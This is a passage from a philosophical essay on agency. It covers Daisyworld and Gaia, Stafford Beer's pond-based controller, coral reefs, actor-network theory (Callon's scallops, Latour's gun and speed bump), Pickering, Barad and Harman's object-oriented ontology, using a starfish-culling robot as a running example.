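Without daisies, *A* is 0.5. At standard brightness, (*Tₑ* + 273)⁴ is 917 × 0.5 ÷ (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), or about 8.09 × 10⁹. The fourth root is 299.9, so the bare planet's temperature is 26.9 °C.

With daisies, the calculation goes like this:

1. When both populations have settled down, each kind grows just fast enough to replace its dead. Both kinds have the same death rate and share the same bare ground, so they must also have the same growth rate.
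2. Black daisies are always 20 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 10 degrees warmer than white ones. They can grow equally fast only if they are equally far from 22.5 °C, on opposite sides of it. So black daisies are at 27.5 °C and white ones at 17.5 °C.
3. At those temperatures the growth rate is 1 − 0.003265 × 25, or 0.918. Growth balances death when the bare fraction is 0.3 ÷ 0.918, which is about 0.33.
4. Putting 27.5 °C and the black albedo into the last equation gives *Tₑ* = 32.5 − 20*A*. Only one albedo satisfies both this and the energy balance, namely 0.533, so the planet's temperature is 21.8 °C.

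Repeating the calculation for a dimmer and a brighter sun gives these results:

| Brightness of the sun | Temperature without daisies | Temperature with daisies | Black daisies cover | White daisies cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10.6 °C | 24.6 °C | 55% | 12% |
| 1.0 | 26.9 °C | 21.8 °C | 27% | 40% |
| 1.2 | 40.9 °C | 20.1 °C | 10% | 58% |

Over this range of solar brightness, the bare planet warms by 30 degrees, while the planet with daisies cools by about 4.5. When the sun brightens, black daisies become too hot and decline, while white daisies, which had been too cold, spread and reflect more light. Watson and Lovelock prove that as long as both kinds survive, the temperature must fall as the sun brightens.

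### Regulation without a goal

A thermostat responds to the difference between its setting and the temperature of the room. Watson and Lovelock stress that Daisyworld has "no physically real reference temperature". Its daisies grow best at 22.5 °C, but no part of the planet compares the actual temperature with that figure.

One could still argue that the planet behaves as if it had a goal. Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects, and Watson and Lovelock made roughly that kind of change. They let white clouds form over the black daisies, so that black daisies now cooled the planet. The white daisies died out, but the black ones kept stabilising the temperature. In this respect the planet does better than the thermostat with the rewired heater.

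The planet's goal is hard to name, because the model doesn't support the obvious candidate, keeping the planet comfortable for daisies. Suppose only black daisies exist and the sun's brightness is 0.8. The first few are at 15.6 °C, below their optimum of 22.5 °C, and they warm the planet as they spread. With the published constants, they keep spreading beyond that point and settle at about 31.6 °C, where they grow at only 73 percent of their best rate. The temperature stabilises only where more daisies mean slower growth, so any single kind of daisy that changes the temperature has to push it past its own optimum first. Orseau and colleagues' comparison between a rule and a goal therefore favours the rule here, since someone who assumed that the planet was trying to suit its daisies would predict the wrong temperature.

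Perhaps an ecosystem's goal is just stability. That would make it very easy to count as an agent, because a marble in a bowl also returns to the same place when you push it. Daisyworld is more complicated than the marble, and living things regulate its temperature, but we don't need to call anything they do trying.

### A planet with no rivals

In 1981 the biochemist W. Ford Doolittle objected that nothing could have made the Earth regulate itself, and Richard Dawkins soon made a similar argument. Natural selection produces adaptations in organisms because organisms vary, compete and leave offspring, but the Earth has no offspring or competitors. Selection could have shaped its climate control only if there had been many planets, most of which failed. Selection among organisms on the Earth could not be relied on to produce that control either, because a plant that put resources into improving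 the air for everyone would lose out to neighbours that benefited from the same air without doing so.

Daisyworld avoids the second difficulty because a daisy's colour affects the daisy itself first. A black daisy in a cold place spreads because it is warmer than its neighbours, and the warming of the planet is a side effect. Lenton and Lovelock (2001) found that letting the daisies' traits mutate can widen the range over which they regulate the temperature, so selection among organisms can improve regulation as well as permit it. But it need not do so. The model links what benefits a daisy to what steadies the planet, while on the real Earth many of life's effects on climate amplify changes. Watson and Lovelock called the step from Daisyworld to the Earth "rather tenuous" and only speculated that if warmth makes life as a whole more active, and active life removes carbon dioxide from the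 air, then warming would tend to limit itself.

Doolittle later came to accept a version of Gaia, arguing that selection can work through survival without reproduction. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 planets with life, half have some stabilising feedback. Each planet with the feedback has a 90 percent chance of keeping its life through each billion years, and each planet without it has a 50 percent chance. After four billion years, about 328 planets with the feedback and 31 without it still have life. More than nine in ten of the survivors therefore regulate themselves, although no planet has reproduced.

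Other defenders of Gaia apply the idea to a single planet over time. An unstable arrangement of organisms and chemistry soon breaks down and the survivors form another, until one lasts. A planet that has had life for billions of years would then probably be in a stable arrangement.

Both replies give a reason to expect regulation on an old living planet, but neither shows that this regulation is an adaptation in the way a heart is. Hearts improved because each generation copied the better ones with small changes. Sorting by survival keeps whatever happens to exist, without building on it in that way. Sorting is also a poor basis for agency, since hard pebbles outlast soft ones on a beach and nobody considers that an action.

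### One self-producing whole, or many agents

Margulis thought Gaia was more than a regulator. She and Dorion Sagan argued that the biosphere produces itself, as a cell does, which would answer the objection that nothing is at stake for a planet. The comparison has some merit, because photosynthesis supplies almost all the oxygen in the air, and some of that oxygen forms the ozone layer, which protects life on land, including plants, from ultraviolet light. Lovelock likened the atmosphere to the paper of a wasps' nest, which living things made but which isn't alive.

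However, the parts of the biosphere depend on one another less tightly than the parts of a cell do. Microbes lived in the sea for more than a billion years before the air contained much oxygen. A cell also makes the membrane that holds it together, whereas gravity holds the atmosphere in place and would do so even on a dead planet. The biosphere certainly contains loops in which living things maintain conditions they need, but it is much less clear that all these loops belong to one thing that maintains itself.

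Bruno Latour drew nearly the opposite lesson from Lovelock. In *Facing Gaia* (2017), he argued that Gaia is neither an organism nor a machine, since both pictures place a whole above the parts and in charge of them. On his reading, Lovelock had discovered that each organism alters its surroundings to suit itself rather than simply adapting to them, so one organism's environment consists largely of what others have done. "Gaia" is then a name for a great many agents whose effects overlap but who do not together form another agent.

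Daisyworld mostly supports Latour. Every change in its temperature comes from the sun or from daisies spreading and dying, and one can describe the whole process without mentioning anything the planet does. But the planet's average albedo appears in the equation for every patch's temperature, so a daisy's fate depends on all the daisies together as well as on its neighbours. Latour can accept that, since a stock market index also affects individual traders without being another trader.

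### A pond to run a steel mill

Ecologists had used ideas from control engineering to describe ponds. In the 1950s Stafford Beer, who led the operational research and cybernetics group at United Steel in Sheffield, tried to use living things, and eventually a pond, as control systems.

Beer thought that the automatic factories expected at the time would not be able to adapt when markets changed, because they lacked a brain. Andrew Pickering's history *The Cybernetic Brain* describes how far Beer got in building one at the Templeborough Rolling Mills. His team reduced 19 kinds of data, such as tons of steel bought, to 12 figures a day, half about the company and half about its surroundings. An adaptive device was then meant to find a balance between the two sets, but nobody had built one, so the mill's managers did this instead.

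The model for the missing device was the homeostat, which the psychiatrist Ross Ashby built in 1948. When an electric current in it went outside set limits, the homeostat switched at random among its 25 internal settings until the current stayed within those limits. Two connected homeostats disturb each other until they reach settings at which both are stable. Beer wanted the factory and its brain to settle together in this way. But Ashby had also shown that a controller needs at least as many possible states as whatever it has to cope with. *The Science of the Unknowable* (Pickering, 2006) explains that Beer therefore needed something with an enormous number of states. Computers were very expensive, and living things already had enough states.

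Beer tried several organisms. He fed iron filings to *Daphnia*, or water fleas, so that he could influence them with magnets and measure electrical changes as they moved. The water filled with tiny magnets, and any organisation that had begun to form collapsed. *Euglena*, single-celled organisms that respond to light, tended to lie still, and the cultures were hard to keep. A colleague then suggested using an entire ecosystem. Beer stocked a large tank from ponds in Derbyshire and Surrey, with water fleas, a leech and countless microbes. *Filtered for water in history* (2019) quotes his description of the equipment, which included four lights of finely adjustable brightness to carry information about the factory into the water and sensitive photocells to pick up the response. According to Metanexus, a manager would have reinforced the responses he approved of until he could leave the pond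 in charge.

His friend Gordon Pask worked with chemicals instead. Pask placed small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, and when he passed a current through it, threads of iron grew between them. The threads carried current more easily than the liquid, which changed where further threads grew. They dissolved when the current stopped. Armstrong and Hughes report that Pask and Beer together got such a system to respond to the vibrations of passing traffic, an experiment they describe as "growing an ear".

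The pond never ran anything. In 1962 Beer reported that he still tinkered with the tank at night, and the project went no further. Pickering blames a practical failure to connect the factory usefully to any sufficiently complex living system, not an error of principle. That seems fair but incomplete. A plausible explanation for the failure is that a change in the lights had to affect the pond in a way that corresponded to how a change in orders affected the mill, and there was no reason why it should. Living Architecture, a later project that Armstrong and Hughes describe, divides the work differently. Microbes in its hollow "bricks" clean waste water and produce a little electricity, while an artificial intelligence monitors the current and adjusts what flows in.

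Even if the pond had worked, none of its states would have been about steel, except in the derived sense that Beer had decided what the lights stood for. It would have taken part in running the mill, because what the mill did would have depended on it, but its organisms would only have been eating, swimming and dividing. Pickering (2008), in *Beyond design*, values the work as engineering that doesn't try to dominate nature through knowledge. One can share that admiration and still doubt that the pond was an agent, especially since Beer's tank, not the pond itself, supplied its boundary.

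### Where a reef stands

A coral reef is a better candidate for agency than a pond in a tank, because corals build the limestone on which later corals grow. In the broad sense of agency, in which fire acts on a log, a reef acts on the waves that break over it. It also participates in much of what happens around it, since fisheries and coastlines would develop differently without it.

A reef doesn't act intentionally. Nothing in it could plausibly count as the reef's own beliefs or desires, as opposed to those of a fish. Dennett's test is easier to pass, but a reef does badly on it too. If we predict what the reef will do by assuming that it wants to keep its coral, every starfish outbreak will surprise us. Ecologists forecast outbreaks better by looking at spawning, currents and food.

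The self-maintenance theory gives a more mixed result. Its limestone gives a reef some claim to be an individual, though coral larvae from other reefs help it recover. The reef has a weaker claim to be the source of its exchanges with its surroundings. Corals feed, and the algae inside them capture light, but no process involving the reef as a whole changes how it interacts with the sea in the way that a bacterium's metabolism can change how it swims.

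The hardest condition for the reef to meet is having norms of its own. If starfish strip the coral and seaweed takes over, the change is bad for the corals and good for the seaweed. Whether it is bad for the reef depends on whether "the reef" means the coral or whatever lives at that spot, which is O'Neill's problem with the lake. When a bacterium's metabolism fails, its parts can't carry on as another kind of bacterium, so we can say that something has gone wrong for it without first choosing a description. With a reef we do have to choose, and people usually choose the coral because they value it. They may have excellent reasons to protect it, and a legislature can make a river a legal person, but they are then judging the reef by a human standard rather than by a norm of its own.

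## Agency as an effect of relations: actor-network theory and agential realism

Beliefs, representations and a metabolism, as criteria for agency, all concern the agent itself. A reef does badly by these criteria partly because it is hard to say where the reef begins and ends. Actor-network theorists start with connections. They look for whatever made a difference to the course of events, and treat the ability to act as something that people and things gain or lose through their relations with one another. Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed the theory in the 1980s from studies of scientists and engineers at work. Its best-known case study concerns a French fishery.

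### The scallops of St Brieuc Bay

During the 1970s, scallops became scarce off Brest, in Brittany. Starfish ate them, hard winters chilled the water, and fishermen dredged all year, giving the scallops no time to reproduce. Stocks in St Brieuc Bay fell more slowly. Fishermen there stayed ashore for half the year because the scallops lose their coral, or roe, in spring and summer, and they believed customers preferred scallops with it.

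*Some elements of a sociology of translation* (Callon, 1986) begins with a conference in Brest in 1972. Three researchers from CNEXO, a French public body for marine research, had seen scallop farming in Japan. Larvae there attached themselves to collectors that hung in the sea and sheltered them from predators. Growers later scattered the young shellfish on the seabed and harvested them after two or three years. But the French species, *Pecten maximus*, was different, and nobody knew whether its larvae anchored themselves at all. The fishermen had seen only the adults that came up in their dredges.

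Callon uses the word "translation" for the process by which the researchers came to speak for everyone else involved. He divides it into four moments, which can overlap:

1. *Problematisation.* The researchers defined who was involved and what each party wanted. The fishermen wanted a lasting income, other scientists wanted knowledge, and the scallops had to survive. All of this, they argued, depended on whether *Pecten maximus* anchors. Callon calls that question an obligatory passage point, because nobody could reach their goal without going through it, and so through the researchers.
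2. *Interessement.* The researchers put devices between their intended allies and whatever might draw them away. For the larvae, they sank lines of fine-netted bags, each with something to attach to, which let water and larvae in but kept starfish out. For the fishermen's representatives, they held meetings and showed graphs of the falling stock.
3. *Enrolment.* The allies then had to take up their roles. More larvae anchored in the innermost parts of the bay, where the tidal currents are weakest, and within five metres of the bottom. Scallops developed slowly on straw and broom, which let too little water through. Other scientists accepted the results once the researchers had acknowledged earlier work, and the fishermen's representatives agreed without discussion.
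4. *Mobilisation.* A few individuals stood for many. About a hundred larvae represented all the scallops in the bay, and a few delegates represented the fishermen. The researchers turned the larvae into numbers and the numbers into curves, which they presented at Brest in November 1974.

Then both alliances broke down. When the researchers repeated the experiment in later years, the collectors stayed empty, which they blamed on water temperature, currents, predators and disease. The scallops from the one good season grew on the seabed inside a concrete belt until a crowd of fishermen took them one Christmas Eve. The anchored larvae had proved poor representatives of scallops in general, and the delegates poor representatives of the fishermen. Callon calls both events "dissidence". Lezaun (2017) retells the case in *Actor-Network Theory* as a success for the scientists, but Callon's account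 ends with sceptical funders and the project in trouble.

### The same words for larvae and fishermen

Callon follows three principles in telling this story. *Generalised agnosticism* means he doesn't take sides about scallops or about what the fishermen really want. *Generalised symmetry* means he describes people and natural things in the same vocabulary. *Free association* means he follows the connections that the people in the story make, without deciding in advance which events are natural and which are social.

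Generalised symmetry extends a rule that David Bloor proposed in the 1970s. He asked sociologists to explain true and false scientific beliefs by the same kinds of cause, instead of explaining the true ones by evidence and the false ones by prejudice. Callon thought that sociologists who followed this rule did not take it far enough. They treated claims about nature as open to question, but not claims about the social classes, interests or norms they used to explain how scientific disputes ended, even though sociologists argue about classes and norms at least as much as biologists argue about scallops.

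So Callon writes that the researchers "negotiate" with the larvae, which later "refuse" to enter the collectors. He warns readers not to take this as anthropomorphism. The scallops' behaviour might come from their genes, a divine plan or anything else, and all that matters for his purposes is how the people involved defined it. He is equally noncommittal about why the fishermen act as they do. The rule therefore suspends judgement about the minds of scallops and people alike. Callon says his account is "no more, but no less valid, than any other".

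The case shows that the larvae mattered to the outcome as much as the fishermen did, so a history that mentioned only people would leave out half the reason the project failed. But a rule of description can't show that scallops are agents, just as recording a person's chess moves and a program's in the same notation doesn't show that both are thinking.

The shared vocabulary also hides a difference between the larvae and the fishermen that is visible in Callon's own story. After the two failures, the researchers modified the collectors for the larvae and began a campaign to educate the fishermen. They could try to persuade the fishermen because the fishermen had reasons for what they did. Larvae and fishermen are far apart on Michael Levin's scale, which ranks things by the most effective way to change what they do.

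### Guns and speed bumps

Latour borrowed the word "actant" from the study of stories, where it covers anything that plays a part in the plot. Lezaun quotes a definition by Latour and Madeleine Akrich, in which an actant is "whatever acts or shifts actions". Latour later defined an actor as anything that changes a state of affairs. In *Reassembling the social*, Latour (2005) counts tools as actors because they "always modify the goals you had in mind". If you draw with charcoal instead of pencil, for instance, you make a different drawing.

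In his best-known example, Latour argues that a person and a gun can change each other. *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, a chapter of his 1999 book *Pandora's Hope*, rejects two slogans about guns. Opponents of unrestricted gun sales say that guns kill people, which implies that the gun turns a good citizen into a criminal. The National Rifle Association answers that people kill people, which implies that the gun only speeds up what its owner would have done anyway. Suppose an angry man wants to injure someone, isn't strong enough and picks up a gun. He may carry out his original plan, in which case the gun is just a tool. But with the gun in his hand, he may form a new goal, to kill. Latour calls the one who then acts a "citizen-gun", meaning the man and the gun together. The gun has changed too, since a gun aimed at someone is a different thing from a gun in a drawer.

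Latour concludes that the various actants must share responsibility for the killing. That is plausible if he means causal responsibility, but nobody would hold the gun morally or legally responsible.

Latour's other example is a speed bump on a university campus. Drivers who might have slowed down to avoid endangering students now slow down to protect their suspension. The chancellor, watching from a window, sees slow cars either way, but the drivers' goal has changed. The French call a speed bump a "sleeping policeman", and Latour says the engineers have delegated a policeman's work to concrete, which keeps slowing cars day and night after the engineers have left. The delegation is imperfect because the speed bump can't wave an ambulance through as a policeman could.

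COTSbot fits this analysis well. A diver with a syringe aims to kill the starfish in front of her. Researchers who let the robot work alone aim, in effect, to kill whatever its software classifies as a starfish. The two goals usually target the same animals, but they differ when the robot encounters one of the laboratory's stickers. The engineers' decisions about shape and colour also continue to affect the reef when no engineer is there.

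The number of actants depends on what is happening. Latour observes that people at a lecture hardly notice an overhead projector while it works, but when it breaks down, it becomes a collection of lenses and bulbs surrounded by repairers. Similarly, COTSbot counts as one actant while it injects starfish, but if its needle lodges in a coral, it becomes a needle, an arm, a detector and several people on a boat.

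### The argument and its weakest premise

From such cases Latour concludes that action in general is a property of associations of actants, a claim that goes well beyond Callon's rule of description. "Boeing 747s do not fly, airlines fly," he writes, because flying takes airports and ticket counters as well as aircraft. He attributes even purposeful action to institutions rather than individual people. In *On recalling ANT*, Latour (1999) compares subjectivity to cable television, which a household has only while it subscribes.

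One can set out the argument like this:

1. Whatever makes a difference to what happens is an actor.
2. Things make such a difference, often by changing what people do or want.
3. The difference that each person or thing makes depends on what it is connected to.
4. So action belongs to associations of people and things, and not to any member alone.

The speed bump is good evidence for the second premise, and the third is hard to deny. The first premise is the weakest, because it is a definition that rival theorists reject. A follower of Davidson can agree that the speed bump slows cars but deny that it acts, since nothing it does is intentional under any description. Latour's examples can't settle the disagreement, because both sides agree about what happens on the campus.

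The conclusion also requires a further assumption, that an ability which depends on a connection belongs to the connected whole. Nobody can swim without water, but swimming is an ability of the swimmer, not of the swimmer and the water together. Similarly, an airliner needs an airport, but its wings provide the lift. The claim about airlines also does not quite fit Latour's later view of Gaia, in which many agents with overlapping effects do not form another agent.

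### Who knows what the scallops did?

The sharpest early criticism came from within the sociology of science. In *Epistemological chicken*, Collins and Yearley (1992) discussed Callon's study of scallops and Latour's study of automatic door closers, and objected that a sociologist has no independent way of finding out what a nonhuman actant does. Callon had read the project's articles, reports and minutes and conducted about twenty interviews, but had not studied any larvae. Lezaun quotes Collins and Yearley's complaint that such an account must rely on "routine methods of scientific research" for its evidence about nonhumans.

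Pickering (1993) restates the objection as a dilemma in *The Mangle of Practice*. Sociologists can study what scientists say about larvae, which means studying people. Or they can say what the larvae themselves did, which in practice means taking the word of whichever scientists won the argument. Simon Schaffer made a related criticism of Latour's book on Louis Pasteur. Latour had set out to show how much Pasteur owed to farmers, hygienists and microbes, but Schaffer thought the book made Pasteur look like a "miracle-worker" again because it said little about how experiments worked.

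In *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, Callon and Latour (1992) replied that their critics, Collins and Yearley, had created the dilemma themselves by assuming that nature belongs to scientists and society to sociologists. Callon and Latour wanted to explain how people come to draw that line. In a passage that Lezaun quotes, they deny ever having been "interested in giving a social explanation of anything". They argued that society itself needs explaining and that things make up a large part of it. As Pickering understands their reply, they also fell back on the theory of stories, in which an actant is a figure in a text and can change from a real thing into a human construct and back as the text proceeds. For example, the anchoring scallop was a fact at Brest in 1974 and a possible accident a few years later.

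This is a good answer to the demand for purely social explanations, but a weaker one to the charge that Callon borrows his evidence from science. Anyone can see that a collector is empty, but finding out whether the larvae failed to attach, died or drifted elsewhere takes marine biology, and the researchers themselves were unsure. Callon can simply report their uncertainty, but then he is describing people's beliefs about larvae. If he says that the larvae made the difference, he is relying on science, which is a problem only for a sociologist who hopes to explain science without relying on any of it.

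### Pickering: things resist, people plan

Pickering, the historian of Beer's pond, agreed with Callon and Latour that machines and substances do things, but he thought their appeal to texts gave up the best part of their approach. He proposed a different way out of the dilemma. During research, scientists don't know what their materials will do either, so a sociologist can follow them as they find out, without relying on the explanations they give afterwards.

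Pickering's example is the bubble chamber, a detector that made the paths of subatomic particles visible. In the early 1950s Donald Glaser, a physicist at the University of Michigan, wanted to study so-called strange particles, which rarely turned up in the vapour-filled detectors of the time. For a given beam, the number of events is proportional to the mass of the target, so Glaser looked for a denser material. He tried several liquids and solids that showed no tracks. Pickering calls each such failure a *resistance* and each change of approach an *accommodation*. In 1952 Glaser succeeded with a liquid under pressure, heated above its normal boiling point. When he released the pressure, bubbles formed along the particles' paths.

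Glaser then tried to use the chamber on cosmic rays, which arrive at unpredictable times. He wired it to a second detector that released the pressure whenever a ray passed through, but no tracks appeared. He concluded that the chamber took longer to expand than the tracks lasted. He had hoped to save small-scale cosmic-ray physics from what he called the "factory environment of big machines", but ended up taking his chamber to a particle accelerator, where the particles arrived on schedule. The resistance had changed both his instrument and his plans. Pickering calls this back-and-forth "the mangle", after the old device for squeezing water out of washing.

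Pickering departs from symmetry on intention. People imagine future states and try to bring them about, and he sees no reason to think that televisions or DNA molecules do the same. He found Malcolm Ashmore's attempt to attribute intentions to a cat flap amusing but unpersuasive.

The development of COTSbot follows Pickering's pattern closely. The poor accuracy of the first detection program was a resistance, and the switch from texture to shape and colour was the accommodation. The corals and the software influenced the design, but only the team was trying to build anything.

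In 1993 it was easier to assume that only people plan. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested in a maze carried information about its own moves several steps ahead. If using such information to choose moves counts as planning, then some machines plan, as Glaser did, though COTSbot and the televisions still do not. Pickering's reason for breaking the symmetry would still hold, because it concerns what planning is rather than who can do it.

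### Barad: agency as something done

Karen Barad, a feminist theorist who trained as a physicist, thinks Pickering, like the people he criticises, still treats agency as a property of individual things, whether they are humans, scallops or weather systems. Barad's theory, agential realism, denies that separate individuals exist before relations.

The argument starts from the physicist Niels Bohr's account of measurement. Measuring an electron's position requires an apparatus with fixed parts, while measuring its momentum requires a part that can move when the electron strikes it, so no apparatus can measure both at once. Bohr held that the electron has no definite position or momentum apart from the arrangement that measures it, not that measuring one quantity disturbs a definite value of the other. On his view, the result describes the electron and the apparatus together, as a single "phenomenon".

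Barad extends this relational view to everything. In a chapter on data-driven systems, Speed and Disley write that in Barad's theory "relations come before relata" (the things related). Barad replaces "interaction", which suggests that separate things exist and then meet, with "intra-action", the process through which things become distinct from one another. Since no agent exists before this process, agency cannot be an attribute that an agent possesses. Barad, quoted by Ruvalcaba de la Garza, instead calls it a "doing".

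It follows that "Does COTSbot have agency?" is a badly formed question. Barad would ask what boundaries the camera, the divers' photographs and the needle produce together. In the laboratory, they produced a boundary that put the stickers with the starfish and the plastic models with everything else. For Barad, making a boundary always excludes something, which raises the question of who is accountable for it. That question is worth asking about any classifier, especially one that controls a poisoned needle, but one can ask it and still believe that starfish were distinct animals before anyone photographed them.

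The weakest step in Barad's argument is the move from electrons to everything else. Physicists still disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics, and in David Bohm's version particles always have definite positions. Even if Bohr was right about electrons, a starfish's position doesn't noticeably depend on the instrument that measures it. Barad could treat the physics only as a model for thinking about boundaries, but would then need another argument for putting relations first. Everyday relations don't provide one, since marriage makes two people spouses but doesn't bring them into existence.

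### If everything acts

A thermostat, a bacterium, a reef, COTSbot and an AI agent all make a difference to what happens, and so do COTSbot's syringe and the bile salts inside it. If making a difference is enough to count as acting, the word "agent" no longer distinguishes the robot from its syringe, a difference that a theory of action was supposed to explain. Lezaun reports a similar complaint, that early actor-network studies found many new actors but presented them all "as being the same".

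Latour usually answers that actor-network theory is a method, not a theory of what the world contains. An investigator who wants to learn what mattered in a case should start with a word that excludes as little as possible. "Actant" still excludes some things. The material inside the collectors was an actant because it affected how the scallops developed, but the colour of the floats presumably was not. An investigator can test whether something is an actant by changing it and seeing whether the result changes. The term therefore isn't empty, but it only separates what mattered from what didn't, which the word "cause" already does.

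Latour's story of the gun suggests a narrower notion of an actor. He calls a gun that merely carries out its owner's plan an intermediary. An actor in the narrower sense changes what others aim at or how they go about it, as a gun does when it changes its owner's plan. The single-dose poison in the robot's syringe qualifies because it made the robot practical. But that makes the poison as much an actor as the robot, so this test doesn't distinguish between them either.

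The best reply keeps the relational account of agency but drops the symmetry between people and things. Kirchhoff, in *Material Agency*, distinguishes a strong and a weak view of the agency of things. On the strong view, which he finds in Latour, when a person and a device produce an activity together, their contributions do not differ in principle. On the weak view, they form a single coupled system, and anyone who ignores the device will misunderstand the activity, but the person's living body makes a special contribution. Like Merleau-Ponty, Kirchhoff uses the example of a blind man's cane, which can extend the man's awareness only because he is the kind of being that perceives and moves. Kirchhoff argues that talk of material agency makes sense only on the weak view.

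Kirchhoff's view accounts for what Callon and Latour noticed without treating a scallop as the equal of a fisherman. It also lets us accept a wide network of causes, which Jane Bennett calls an assemblage, and still ask how its members differ. But it can't replace the other theories of agency, because we still have to say how the members' contributions differ, and the candidates are familiar ones, such as having reasons, having needs of one's own and being able to plan. Graham Harman raises a different objection to Latour, arguing that if a thing is nothing more than its effects on other things, nothing is left to explain how it could change.

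## Agency in object-oriented ontology, and the dispute with relational views

Harman's complaint about Latour comes from his own theory, object-oriented ontology. He took the phrase "object-oriented" half in jest from computer programming, but the theory has no other connection with programming. Ontology is the study of what exists, and Harman holds that objects exist, in an unusually wide sense of the word. A copper atom, a starfish, a robot and a trading company are all objects, and the small ones are no more real than the large ones. Philosophers call a theory that starts by treating everything as equally real a flat ontology. In *Immaterialism*, Harman (2016) counts something as an object if we can't fully replace it with an account of its parts or of its effects.

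Agency is secondary on this view. Social theorists who want to do justice to things usually credit them with agency, and their opponents deny it. Harman thinks both sides skip the question of what things are when they aren't acting. He argues that "a thing acts because it exists rather than existing because it acts", so an idle machine is still the same machine it was when it was working.

### Reducing a thing to its parts or its effects

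Harman holds that we can know only two sorts of fact about a thing, what it is made of and what it does. He thinks philosophers go wrong when they mistake either sort of knowledge for the thing itself. He calls the reduction of a thing to its parts *undermining*. The earliest Greek philosophers did this when they argued over whether everything was really water, air or atoms. *Overmining* reduces a thing to its effects on people or other things, and Harman accuses Latour of it. *Duomining* does both, as when someone holds that a table is only particles and that a particle is only what the equations of physics describe.

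Carrigan (2017), in *Archer and Harman on modes of reduction*, highlights Harman's claim that we can't explain emergence if we reduce a thing to its parts, or change if we reduce it to its effects. Emergence means that a whole can have features its parts lack. Carrigan finds a similar worry in the sociologist Margaret Archer. The same people and equipment can behave quite differently in another arrangement, so a theory that covers only them leaves something out. Harman's favourite example is the Dutch East India Company, which traded for almost two centuries and outlived all its founders.

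The charge of undermining is fairly weak for machines. A list of COTSbot's parts leaves out the robot, but a list with assembly drawings and a copy of the software leaves out very little, since an engineer could build another one from it. Harman could rightly answer that drawings aren't a robot, but no reductionist thinks a drawing can do what the robot does. In his *Editorial Introduction for the Topical Issue "Object-Oriented Ontology and Its Critics"*, Harman says that people needn't avoid explaining things in these ways, which he calls "mining". He objects to the claim that such explanations leave nothing out, and he argues this most carefully against Latour.

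### The argument from change

Harman (2009), in *Prince of Networks*, goes back to a dispute in ancient Greece. The Megarian school held that a thing has a power only while it is using it. Aristotle objected that a man who is sitting down could then never stand up, because while he sits he has no power to stand. Harman turns this objection against Latour, for whom an actor is no more than what it modifies, transforms, perturbs or creates:

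1. If a thing is nothing beyond its present relations, nothing in it could account for its entering different ones.
2. Things do enter different relations.
3. So a thing is more than its present relations.

Harman, who was teaching in Cairo, imagines leaving to become a carpenter in Iowa. The person who arrives in Iowa has to be someone who could belong to either place, not the combination of Harman and his Egyptian university, because that combination no longer exists.

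The argument also assumes that something in the thing itself has to account for the change. Latour would deny this. On his view, a man stands up because nerves excite muscles, which shift his weight onto a firm floor, and the full explanation is a series of actors, each affecting the next. But the nerves and muscles are parts of the man, and they were able to do this while he was still sitting. Harman therefore separates a thing's components, which it needs to some extent, from its outside allies, which it doesn't need. A relationist can accept this distinction and say that the man is a set of relations among his parts. This concedes Harman's point about outward relations but denies that the man has a hidden core beneath his inner ones.

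Another reply is that the present state of a whole system often determines how it will change. In Daisyworld, the sun's brightness and the area each kind of daisy covers determine what happens next, and no daisy holds anything in reserve. But the model also includes a curve for how fast daisies grow at every temperature. A white daisy at 17.5 °C would grow faster at 22.5 °C, and this fact about it isn't one of its present relations to anything.

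Philosophers call such facts dispositions. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. So a relationist could define a thing by its possible relations as well as its actual ones, and premise 1 would no longer apply. Harman rejects this move. He argues that calling an acorn a potential oak describes it by something that doesn't exist yet, when the acorn's actual features are what start the growth. But some defenders of dispositions consider them actual features. George Molnar, whose book *Powers* Harman cites on another matter, held that a thing has its powers in itself, whether or not it ever exercises them. On this view, as on Harman's, a thing has more to it now than its present effects show, and the two differ mainly over whether to call the surplus a power.

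Process philosophers question the second premise. Alfred North Whitehead thought that the world consists of brief events and that an enduring thing is a series of them, each taking up something from those before it. Strictly speaking, then, no single thing leaves Cairo and arrives in Iowa. Harman answers that we still need to know why one event gives way to a different one. Whitehead can reply that each event responds to its predecessors in a partly new way. This explains change about as well as Harman's claim that objects have a surplus, which doesn't tell us which change will come next or when.

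Barad would reject the question, because it presupposes a separate thing that then changes. If relations come first and are always in motion, stability needs explaining more than change does. This is a fair point about the world in general, but it helps less with particular cases, such as why a charged robot can leave its dock while the syringe beside it can't. The obvious explanation includes the robot's motors and battery.

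Latour may have felt the difficulty. In 2005 he used the word "plasma" for everything that no network has yet measured or organised, and suggested that if the networks were the size of the London Underground, the plasma would fill the rest of London. He used it to explain why empires collapse in months and quiet citizens suddenly revolt. *Prince of Networks* treats this as close to an admission that actors have something in reserve beyond their relations. But Latour also wrote that the plasma is "not hidden, simply unknown", which suggests he may have meant only connections that nobody has traced.

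Harman's second argument concerns the present. Merleau-Ponty wrote that a house is the house seen from everywhere. Harman replies that even if every possible observer looked at it from every angle, none of those views would keep the rain off the people inside, so the house must be more than all the views of it. This works well against anyone who reduces a house to how it appears. A relationist will answer that keeping off the rain is also a relation. Harman then has to point out that the house is just as solid on a dry day, which is again a fact about what it *would* do in the rain.

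Together these arguments seem to defeat the strict claim that a thing is nothing but its present outward relations. They don't defeat a relational position that allows for inner structure and dispositions. They also don't come close to establishing Harman's view that things have a reality no relation can reach.

### How things that never touch can affect one another

Harman (2007) argues for that stronger view in *On Vicarious Causation*. He starts from Martin Heidegger's observation that a carpenter hardly notices a hammer until it breaks. Readers usually take this to mean that using things comes before theorising about them. Harman thinks use is no more complete than theory, since the hammer has features that neither the carpenter nor a physicist deals with. He then applies the argument to interactions that don't involve people. Fire burns cotton without responding to its smell, so the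 fire too interacts with only a simplified version of the cotton. He says the cotton *withdraws* from the fire, and that everything withdraws from everything else in the same way.

Withdrawal, in Harman's sense, differs from ordinary secrecy because it is a surplus in a thing that no person and no other thing can reach. Wiltse (2020), in *Relating to Things*, describes phones that report their owners' movements to companies, which then try to influence what the owners do next. The same collection has a chapter on the Morse Things, sets of Wi-Fi-connected bowls and cups that designers placed in people's homes to explore withdrawal. The people who live with these devices may not know what the devices do, but the companies and the designers know.

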